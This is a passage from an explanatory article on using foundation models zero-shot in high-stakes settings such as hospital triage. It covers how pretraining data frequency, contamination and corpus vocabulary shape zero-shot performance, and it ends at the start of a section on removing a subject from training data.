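# Zero-shot use of foundation models in high-stakes tasks: dependence on undisclosed training data and testing before deployment

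## What zero-shot use means and how it differs from training a system for one task

A foundation model, or general-purpose model, is an AI model trained on broad data for use in many tasks rather than one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term "foundation model". Zero-shot use means instructing such a model to do a task without giving it worked examples in the prompt or training it further on that task. It raises particular concern in high-stakes tasks, where errors can seriously affect a person's life, health, liberty, income or access to services.

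Suppose a hospital wants software that ranks waiting emergency patients by urgency. It could build a task-specific system, which is a model trained on labelled examples of the one task it will perform. The hospital would gather records of, say, 50,000 past visits. Each record would pair the information the triage nurse had when the patient arrived (age, pulse, blood pressure, main complaint) with a label, such as the urgency level that senior clinicians later agreed on. A learning algorithm would adjust the model until its outputs closely matched the labels, and the hospital would then test the model on visits it had kept out of training.

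Alternatively, a member of staff could paste a patient's details into a general model and ask it to rate the urgency from 1 to 5. This takes minutes, and the answers may be good. But the hospital has supplied no example cases of its own. The model's ability to rate urgency comes from data that other people selected and that the hospital usually cannot inspect.

### Pretraining, post-training and prompting

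Developers build a language model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. The model learns to predict text across a very large collection, the corpus. Nobody has to label anything because the text itself provides the right answers, an approach called self-supervision. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the token that came next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. This procedure doesn't target triage, but a passage in a nursing textbook is easier to predict for a model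 whose parameters encode that a racing pulse with low blood pressure is dangerous.

Post-training is further training that makes a pretrained model follow instructions, behave as its developer wants or reason better. Developers may train the model on instructions paired with good responses, or reward it for responses that human raters prefer. These steps can improve the model's performance on particular tasks, but Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that most of them leave the model dependent on the internal representation that pretraining built. Post-training also adds more data, which may include medical questions.

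Prompting comes last and changes no parameters, so everything specific to the hospital's task has to fit into the prompt. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* stresses that systems built on a foundation model therefore inherit its defects. Two hospitals that buy triage products from different suppliers may get the same mistakes if both suppliers use the same model.

### How a prompt produces an answer

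Let $x$ be the prompt, containing the patient's details and the instruction, and let a candidate answer $a$ consist of the tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_n$. The model's probability for the whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

An evaluator can compute $P(a \mid x)$, the probability of answer $a$ given prompt $x$, for every candidate and choose the most probable one. This puts long answers at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Brown and colleagues therefore compared likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tasks. On a few datasets, they instead divided $P(a \mid x)$ by the probability of the same answer after a bare cue such as "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are likely in any context. A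 chat product normally uses the same token probabilities to write its reply one token at a time.

The calculation is simplest when every option has a one-letter name. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested an open medical model in this way on hospital records. Their sample input describes a 67-year-old man who arrives by ambulance, short of breath, with a pulse of 118, a blood pressure of 96/58 and an oxygen saturation of 91%. The question is whether the visit will end in admission. The model produces a raw score $\ell_i$ for each option letter, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

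$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

A higher temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even. For example, if three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $T = 1$, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Models that link images to text work by distance. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that converts an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and another that does the same for a text. Its developers trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so that matching pairs end up close to each other and mismatched pairs far apart. To classify an image $I$, the user writes each possible label as a short text $t_k$, and the system picks the label whose vector points most nearly in the direction of the image's vector:

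$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \frac{f(I) \cdot g(t_k)}{\lVert f(I) \rVert \, \lVert g(t_k) \rVert}$$

Here $f$ is the image network and $g$ is the text network. Because the labels are texts, their wording affects the result. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, documents this effect and reports weak results on specialised tasks such as detecting tumours.

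Lee and colleagues compared such answers with those of a system trained for the task. For predicting admission at triage, they measured the chance that a patient who was admitted gets a higher score than one who was not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MedJev scored 0.745, and Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it is built on, scored 0.756. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.809 after training on at most 1,000 local cases, and it needed only about 200 to match MedJev. For predicting death in hospital, MedJev scored 0.926 and XGBoost 0.902, although the difference was within the margin of error. Lee and colleagues attribute this pattern to the fact that admission depends partly on how a hospital runs, which local cases reflect. MedJev ranked patients well by risk of death, but it put their average risk at 31% when 2.6% of them died. The prompt did not contain the local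 death rate.

*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting the urgency level itself. Further training on the task substantially improved the exact-match accuracy of every family of small open models in the study. The best of these trained models equalled or beat two commercial models used zero-shot, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both commercial models date from 2025, so the trained models' advantage over current ones may be smaller.

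### How the term changed its meaning

"Zero-shot" once had a narrower meaning. In *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009) set out to build a classifier that could predict classes missing from its training set, using a knowledge base of the classes' properties. In the usual example, a model trained on pictures of horses but not zebras may still label a zebra correctly if it also has the information that a zebra looks like a striped horse. Researchers running this kind of experiment know exactly what the model has not seen because they left it out themselves.

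The CLIP paper extended the term "zero-shot" from unseen categories to unseen datasets. CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, from 11.5% to 76.2%. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) credits this result with shifting the field's goal from unseen classes to unseen tasks. But CLIP's developers had not removed ImageNet's classes from its 400 million training pairs, so when CLIP correctly labels a zebra, that is not evidence that it can recognise an animal it has never seen.

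The usual definitions for language models come from Brown and colleagues. Zero-shot means giving the model an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot means giving it one demonstration, and few-shot means giving it as many as fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100. These terms count only the examples in the prompt, not those in the training corpus. Some other definitions at the time were stricter. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) notes that usage varied between papers and adopts a 2019 definition under which the model must have seen neither labelled examples of the task nor its set of labels. A model trained on much of the web would probably not meet that definition even for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

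A use can now be called zero-shot whether or not the training data contained the task. Brown and colleagues said they meant their terms to be neutral on this point. For few-shot prompts, they described a range of possibilities, from a training set that holds examples just like the test cases, through a model that recognises a familiar task in a new format, to one that learns a skill from scratch. They reasoned that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, whereas unscrambling words or using invented ones may be new to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, so the model has even less from which to learn a new task. Triage is probably a familiar task, because guidelines and practice cases are available online, but this is a guess without access to the training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that training datasets are so large that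 there is almost never a guarantee that a benchmark is truly zero-shot for a language model.

*A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes replacing "zero-shot" with "any-task inference", which describes how researchers test a model and makes no claim about its training. If tasks vary continuously, as points on a line do, the chance that a test task exactly repeats one from training is zero. If the list of possible tasks is finite, a model could in principle memorise them all. The continuous case offers little reassurance to a hospital, which chooses from a short list of tasks that people have written about for decades.

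MedJev shows how broadly the term "zero-shot" can be applied. Lee and colleagues call its results zero-shot because the model had no labelled examples of the tasks, but they had adapted it on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, the hospital records that also supplied the patient-level test cases. MedJev did better than Qwen3.5-9B at predicting death but worse at predicting admission two hours after arrival. The two models differ in both the training on those notes and earlier training for MedJev's answer format, so comparing their scores does not show how much the notes contributed.

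### What makes a task-specific system easier to test

Evaluators test a task-specific system by running it on labelled cases kept out of training and counting how often it is right. Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make such evaluations dependable. First, the target is clear, because the system is tested on the same task it was trained to do. Second, the inputs are bounded. A triage system that accepts eight fields and returns one of five levels will only receive inputs of that kind, so an evaluator can sample them. Third, the results are reproducible, because another team can check the score using the same inputs, outputs and measure.

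General models lack these properties, they argue. A model trained to predict the next word has no specific target for triage, so evaluators use benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning. These benchmarks are often multiple-choice, and their connection to any particular job is frequently weak. The inputs can be anything a user types or uploads. Results are also hard to generalize, because changes in prompting or further training can make the same model behave quite differently on what looks like the same task.

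This argument is persuasive for a model considered by itself, but less so once someone specifies how the model will be used. Lee and colleagues specified the input fields, the moment of prediction, the wording of the question and the possible outcomes, then scored the zero-shot models and XGBoost on the same patients. Their test therefore had a defined target and a limited range of inputs. Fixing the prompt and model version also restores much of the reproducibility, as long as the supplier keeps that version available. This is compatible with the view of Wang and colleagues, who hold that concrete harms appear only when a model is combined with an application. The task-specific system still has one advantage, because Lee and colleagues could make sure that no patient appeared in both XGBoost's training set and the test set. An outside team cannot do this for a model whose training data is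 undisclosed.

### Documents, learning and prompts

An evaluator of a general model may not know which documents the developer trained it on, what the model learned from them, or how much of that learning it uses in response to a given prompt, and finding out one of these does not reveal the others.

Even full access to a model's training data may reveal little about how that data affected its test scores. Brown and colleagues had the whole corpus for GPT-3 and tried to delete the benchmark questions from it, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They later found 132 items of the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, in the training data in a different format. Their overlap check flagged 45% of that test's examples. Accuracy on the remaining examples was only 2.6% lower, so the test items in the corpus seem to have had little effect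 on the score.

A video experiment separates the effect of how a model is trained from the effect of how answers are extracted from it. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained vision models on the same 868 hours of recordings from cameras worn on young children's heads, but varied the training exercise. One version predicted a video frame from the complete preceding frame and a tenth of the new one, while other versions had parts of both frames hidden equally. The researchers then extracted answers either by matching internal features between frames or by making a small change to the input and measuring how the prediction shifted. Of the four combinations, training with a complete preceding frame and extracting answers through small input changes worked best at tracking motion, judging depth and outlining objects. With feature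 matching, that same model was roughly on a par with earlier self-supervised models. With the input-change method, and no change to its parameters, it was competitive with systems trained specifically for each task. Aw and colleagues therefore caution that a poor zero-shot result does not show that a model has failed to learn something useful.

Their models handle video, not clinical text, but language models depend on the prompt in a similar way. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly from an instruction alone, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with many, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of the expected answers were unfamiliar to the model. The examples may therefore have helped partly by showing the answer format for facts the model had already learned.

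Suppose the general model rates a patient with an unusual heart attack as not urgent. The training data may have included few such cases, and models tend to be less accurate on things that appear rarely in their training data. The model may have learned little from the cases that were included. Or it may have learned the right association, but the prompt may have failed to elicit it. The hospital can investigate this last possibility by rewording the prompt and testing it on cases with known outcomes. To address the other two, the hospital would need to train the model further, add relevant text to the prompt, or use a different model.

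## Comparing open training corpora with zero-shot performance

To test whether a model does worse on things that are rare in its training data, researchers need a model with a public training corpus and a benchmark in which each question concerns an identifiable thing, such as a bird species or a poet's birthplace. They count the training examples in which each thing appears, called its concept frequency, and plot the model's accuracy against that count. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, with each step multiplying the count by ten, because counts range from a handful to millions.

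### The log-linear trend in image models

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues applied this design to 34 models and five public datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. Ten of the models were versions of CLIP, and the other 24 generated images from text. The team took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of classification, retrieval and image generation. Most of the concepts were objects, but some were scenes or activities, such as brushing teeth.

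A caption may omit what the picture shows or mention something that isn't in it, so the team counted an example only if the caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging model also found the concept in the picture. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the picture and caption had no concept in common.

Performance rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the count in all 16 of the main comparisons. For a concept that appears in $f$ training examples,

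$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} f$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ is the number of percentage points gained each time the count grows tenfold. As an illustration, suppose $\beta$ is 10 and a model is right 40% of the time about a concept with 1,000 examples. Reaching 60% takes two tenfold increases, which means 100 times as many examples, or 100,000. Reaching 80% would take 10 million. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's reported scores do not demonstrate zero-shot generalisation in the older sense.

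The training data is also more likely to contain near copies of the test images for common concepts, and those copies alone might produce the trend. To check, the team removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million and analysed models trained on the rest. Accuracy was substantially lower, but it still rose with concept frequency in the same log-linear way.

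Another possibility is that rare things are harder to recognise. Comparing web datasets cannot rule this out, because largely the same concepts are common in each, with correlations between their counts ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. The team therefore also examined models trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts. The same trend appeared, which makes it less likely that difficulty explains all of it.

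Finally, the team collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts across all the datasets, including eggnog, the wormsnake and a bird called the tropical kingbird. They tested 40 CLIP models on these images, and accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Larger models did better, and among them the gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose, with each additional point on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts. Part of the gap may come from the choice of concepts, since similar snakes or birds are hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples.

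The straight lines also make frequency look like a better predictor of performance on a single concept than it is. Each point is an average over many concepts with similar counts, so the lines don't show how much performance varies among those concepts.

### Rare combinations of common things

A heart attack is a common topic in medical text, but a heart attack in a young patient whose only complaint is jaw pain is not. Counting single concepts would miss this. Researchers have studied the same problem in images by counting how often two words occur together in captions, compared with how often they would by chance. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

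$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If two words each appear in 1% of captions, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they appear together in 0.1%, the ratio of observed to expected frequency is 10 and the PMI is positive. Pairs that appear together less often than expected by chance have a negative PMI, even if both words are common.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, generated 200,000 pictures that each combined an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP's accuracy in naming the object had a correlation of 0.97 with the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI). Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. A much larger version of CLIP reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

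An image generator may draw unusual scenes badly, which would itself make them harder to classify. Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, and accuracy was up to 10 points lower when the pasted object rarely appeared with the main one. Further training on edited photographs nearly removed that gap but made little difference on the generated pictures, even though the two tests are closely related.

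CLIP can still handle pairs of objects that never appeared together in its training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP models on retrieval using such pairs. The models did consistently well, and each object's individual frequency in the training data predicted their performance. This is compatible with Qu and Xie's result, because a model can often handle unfamiliar pairs and still do worse on them than on familiar ones.

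Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, studied what a model does better when it has seen a verb and noun together in training. They used a model trained on first-person video to find kitchen clips matching descriptions such as "cut onion". On a 100-point measure of how highly the right clips ranked, the model scored 24.3 when the verb and noun had occurred together in training and 14.9 when they had occurred only separately. The second score was no better than the 15.0 for descriptions with a verb or noun missing from the training data.

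They then compared the correct description of a clip ("cut onion") with one that had the wrong noun ("cut tomato") and one that had the wrong verb ("wash onion"). For verb-noun pairs that were more frequent in training, the model favoured the correct noun more strongly but the correct verb slightly less. Higher retrieval scores on familiar actions therefore did not mean that the model was better at telling the actions apart.

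Guo and Wray also analysed individual pairs instead of averages. Among pairs that had occurred in training, the verb, noun and pair counts together explained 2.5% to 20% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure. Frequency therefore predicts performance in an individual case much less well than the straight lines in the earlier study might suggest.

### Arithmetic and facts in language models

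The early results on language models come from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public corpus of mostly English text, and similar collections. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to multiply two numbers. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was over 20 percentage points more accurate when the first number was 24, which is more frequent in the Pile, than when it was 23. The gap between the most and the least frequent tenth of numbers was 78 points. With no examples, accuracy was only 5.4%, and the gap was 18 points.

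The model had ample exposure to every number in this test, since even the rarer ones appeared millions of times. But the frequent numbers probably include many round ones, such as 10 and 50, which are easy to multiply. Two-digit multiplication is no longer hard for leading models, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared accuracy on factual questions with the number of documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The prompts included four worked examples, so this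 was not zero-shot use. Counts of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, predicted accuracy less well, and did not predict it at all for questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents.

The counts were rough. In a sample the researchers read, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Random counting errors tend to weaken a correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger than measured.

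Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions about rare facts were harder for people. Human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is only partly reassuring, because the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. Their accuracy shows that the questions were easy to answer from a text, but the facts could still be hard to remember.

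Giving the model a relevant document also helps. When a search system found one and added it to the prompt, accuracy depended much less on how often the fact appeared in pretraining. Some dependence remained because the search systems were somewhat worse at finding documents about rare facts. A hospital could use this method to add its guidelines to the triage prompt, but it would have to test the search as well as the model.

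### Tests on newer models

Recent tests of commercial models with undisclosed corpora use substitutes for concept frequency, and there is some evidence that such substitutes work. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted people, places and other entities in the open corpus behind the OLMo models and found that the counts correlate strongly with popularity on Wikipedia. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which examined whether models invent authors for academic papers, used citation counts after checking them against how often the papers' titles appear in a large text collection.

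*Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models' recall of facts about 600 entities and measured each entity's popularity by its number of statements on Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the known facts about the least popular group, 29% for the middle group and 39% for the most popular, while the share of its statements that were correct stayed between 75% and 79%. Its answers about obscure entities were therefore less complete but not much less accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 also recalled more about popular entities, and its statements about them were more accurate too. Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 10% of the known facts in every group, so popularity could make little difference.

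Reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer, have reduced the effect of frequency without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. The model did far better than earlier ones, but it was still more accurate and needed fewer intermediate tokens on probable examples than on improbable ones. Several generations of reasoning models have appeared since, so the remaining gap may now be smaller.

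The most detailed recent evidence comes from OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their developers published the full training corpus and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests these checkpoints on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 212 million times in the corpus and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that simply picks the more frequent name would wrongly choose France.

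The researchers tried to predict each checkpoint's choices from which name was more frequent, which came first in the question, and which answer was correct. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer. At later checkpoints, position in the question became the best predictor. The two larger models eventually learned to compare the areas of countries correctly, but the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never did.

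Choosing the more frequent name often works, because larger countries tend to appear more often in text (correlation 0.62). A model could therefore score well above chance on a random sample of countries without comparing their areas. An evaluator can detect this by separately testing cases where the rarer answer is correct. For triage, these might include patients with common complaints but uncommon, dangerous causes.

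### Race and disease in web text

Counts can also show which things a corpus mentions together, and a model may learn these associations whether or not they are accurate. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) searched RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, for 18 diseases and recorded which terms for race and gender appeared within 50 words of each mention. Only about 8% of the mentions had a racial term nearby. Among those terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 7.9% referred to Hispanic people, who make up almost 19%.

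These percentages do not directly measure prejudice in the texts. "Black" is also a colour, which inflates the count, and writers often mention a patient's race only when the patient is not white. Some diseases are more common in some groups, so the researchers also compared the text with estimates of who has each disease in the United States. The text still over-represented Black people for every disease except hepatitis B.

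They then compared the corpus with patient cases that GPT-4 had written for the same diseases in an earlier study. For high blood pressure, Black patients were somewhat over-represented in the corpus and far more so in GPT-4's cases. For tuberculosis, Hispanic patients were under-represented in the corpus but over-represented in GPT-4's cases. If GPT-4 had simply reproduced the frequencies in the corpus, its tuberculosis cases should have under-represented Hispanic patients too.

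Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may form a strong association from a few passages or through an intermediate idea, for example by connecting race with poverty and poverty with illness. A more basic limitation of the comparison is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely RedPajama, which imitates the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, resembles GPT-4's training data. Post-training could also have changed the associations.

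A hospital therefore could not use such counts to predict whether a model's triage ratings depend on race, even if it had the model's training corpus. The counts can suggest which diseases and groups to examine, but measuring the effect of race on the ratings requires a counterfactual audit, in which the evaluator changes only the patient's stated race and compares the ratings.

### Answers, procedures and new proofs

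Frequency matters most when a question asks for a fact. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared four kinds of task using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They looked for pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and estimated from the corpus how often the second phrase accompanies the first:

$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{C(s^x, s^y)}{C(s^x)}$$

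Here $C(s^x)$ is the count of the question phrase $s^x$, and $C(s^x, s^y)$ is the number of documents that contain both it and the answer phrase $s^y$. The researchers checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to answer phrases that had higher values in the corpus. They call a strong correlation "distributional memorisation". This is much broader than the usual meaning of memorisation, which is reproducing a training text word for word.

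The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad exam covering subjects from law to mathematics, and not significant for translation. In larger models, it increased for trivia and decreased for translation and reasoning, although accuracy improved on all three. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues treat a weaker correlation as more generalisation. A model that answered at random would count as generalising very well by that definition, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy.

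Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints of smaller models, with up to 12 billion parameters. Three simple statistics explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words in ordinary sentences: the word's frequency, the frequency of the short sequence ending in it, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. But most words in ordinary sentences are easy to predict from such statistics, which may not be true of the words that determine whether an answer to a difficult question is correct.

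Correlations of this kind do not identify the particular documents behind an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find them with influence functions. The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model again without it and see how the answer changes, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the effect of giving a document $x$ slightly more weight in training:

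$$I(x) \approx -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, and $L$ is the model's error in predicting the document. The last factor describes how learning from the document would change the parameters, and the first describes how such a change would affect the answer. The matrix $H$ adjusts for the fact that some parameter changes raise the overall training error more than others. For models with billions of parameters, researchers can only approximate $H$.

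Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. They then searched the top 500 documents for the answer. With the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

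The documents that influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to solve that type of problem. For problems about calculating the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents always included some that gave the method as a formula or as computer code. The same documents tended to influence the answers to different problems of the same type, whereas the documents that influenced factual answers mostly changed from question to question.

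The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so influential documents containing the mathematical answers could have been missing from it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they did find answers to some of the steps in sampled documents that ranked low for influence. They also left out post-training documents and studied only easy problems, so their result may not apply to how a model works through a medical case.

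Two mathematical results from 2026 make it harder still to explain all of a model's performance by retrieval. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, that the proof's construction is completely new. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). Nobody had found these proofs before, so no corpus could have contained them, and a model's dependence on its training data cannot mean that it only repeats that data.

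The findings about rare facts still apply. A model that can combine known methods into a new proof may still be unable to recall the usual dose of a rarely prescribed drug, because it cannot work out by reasoning a number it never learned. Triage needs both recall and reasoning. For example, the model has to know that a certain drug can hide the signs of shock and apply this to the patient described in the prompt. A nurse also usually cannot check an urgency rating before acting on it in the way that mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

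### What the correlations leave open

Besides having more training examples, common concepts probably have clearer photographs, more consistent names and more varied documents about them, and developers may cover them more thoroughly in post-training. Any of these could improve accuracy. The controls used by Udandarao and colleagues exclude near copies of test images and make it unlikely that difficulty alone explains the results, but they do not separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their quality. Chan and colleagues likewise say that their results for OLMo-2 do not show that the data played a causal role at that scale.

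Developers could improve a model by adding more documents about a rare disease if performance depends on the number of examples, but more of the same would achieve little if the problem is that existing documents describe the disease poorly. Finding out which is true requires retraining models on altered data, and Kandpal and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind alongside their counts.

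The method is also hard to extend from named things to decisions. It is fairly clear what to count for a question about Dante's birthplace, but for a triage rating an evaluator could count documents about the disease, its symptoms, that combination of symptoms in patients of the same age, or triage itself. Each choice could rank the same patients differently, and the results for both facts and images show that counting single terms is not always enough. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues needed a set of questions with known answers before they could decide which phrases to count. A hospital with such a set for triage could measure the model's accuracy directly, without access to the corpus.

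## Experiments that change the training data

A training experiment can show whether a model does better on common diseases because there are more documents about them or because those documents are of higher quality, which corpus counts cannot show. Researchers train two models with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens, and change only the documents they want to study. If the models' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the change in the documents caused the difference.

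Chance affects a model's results because training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the documents in random order. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten 410-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines both. The models' overall scores on a test of stereotypes varied by 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. A difference between two single models on a narrow measure may therefore be mostly noise, so it helps to train several models on each version of the data.

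Researchers who remove documents must also replace them with other text to keep the number of tokens the same. Strictly speaking, these experiments therefore measure the effect of training on one set of documents instead of another.

### Matching the vocabulary of a test

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, studied whether models get higher zero-shot scores when their training corpus uses words in similar proportions to the test. They measured the match with word-level unigram cross-entropy (UCE):

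$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

Here $Q(w)$ is the fraction of words in the benchmark that are $w$, and $P(w)$ is the same fraction for the training corpus. The result is in bits, and a lower value means a closer match.

Suppose a benchmark consists of just two words, "fever" and "rash", in equal numbers, so that $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$. A corpus with the same proportions has a UCE of 1 bit, the lowest possible value for this benchmark. If "fever" makes up 90% of the corpus and "rash" 10%, so that $P = (0.9, 0.1)$, the value is

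$$-0.5\log_2 0.9 - 0.5\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.08 + 1.66 = 1.74 \text{ bits}$$

Most of this total comes from "rash", because the logarithm heavily penalises a corpus in which a common benchmark word is rare. The lowest possible value differs between benchmarks, so UCE is suitable for comparing corpora on one benchmark but not for comparing benchmarks.

The team trained models with 0.4, 1.3 and 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on public web corpora. For the largest models, the corpus with the lower UCE gave the higher accuracy on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, was best for science questions, but C4, an older and less selective collection, gave higher accuracy than FineWeb-Edu on four tests of everyday reasoning. Every corpus contained nearly all of the benchmarks' words, so the corpora differed in how often each word appeared.

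Because these corpora also differ in genre and quality, the team ran a second experiment within single corpora. They calculated how much removing each document would lower the UCE for a group of seven benchmarks. They then kept the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the documents, or all of them, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. They repeated every run with three seeds.

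With the DCLM web corpus, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose at every step as the selection became stricter. Accuracy had a correlation of -0.997 with UCE and rose by about 14 percentage points per bit as UCE fell. The selections spanned only about 0.3 bits, so the total gain was about 4 points. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. With FineWeb-Edu, the slope was only about 8 points per bit, and most of the gain came from dropping the worst-matching fifth of the documents.

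The correlation is less impressive than it looks because it summarises only five averages. The lack of a trend on the other four benchmarks is more informative, because those scores should also have risen if the filter had simply picked better writing. But documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary probably also share its topics and style, and the experiment does not separate the effects of topic and style from those of word frequency. UCE also failed to rank corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

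Contamination, meaning copies of test questions in the training data, explains little of the gain. Kim and colleagues removed the DCLM documents they had flagged for sharing a 13-word sequence with a benchmark, then retrained, and 3.4 of the original 4.1 points remained. Copied questions can still raise a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) added 50 questions from each of five benchmarks to the training data and gradually changed the training objective to encourage memorisation. Accuracy rose on those questions and stayed about the same on the 950 others from each benchmark.

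Kim and colleagues describe their gains as an upper bound because they already had the test when they selected documents. A hospital cannot calculate UCE for a model with an undisclosed corpus, but the result is still reason to be cautious about published medical scores. Exam questions are written in full sentences, whereas triage notes are full of abbreviations and fragments. If the training text looks more like the exams than the notes, the exam scores may overstate how well the model handles the notes.

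### Removing a subject

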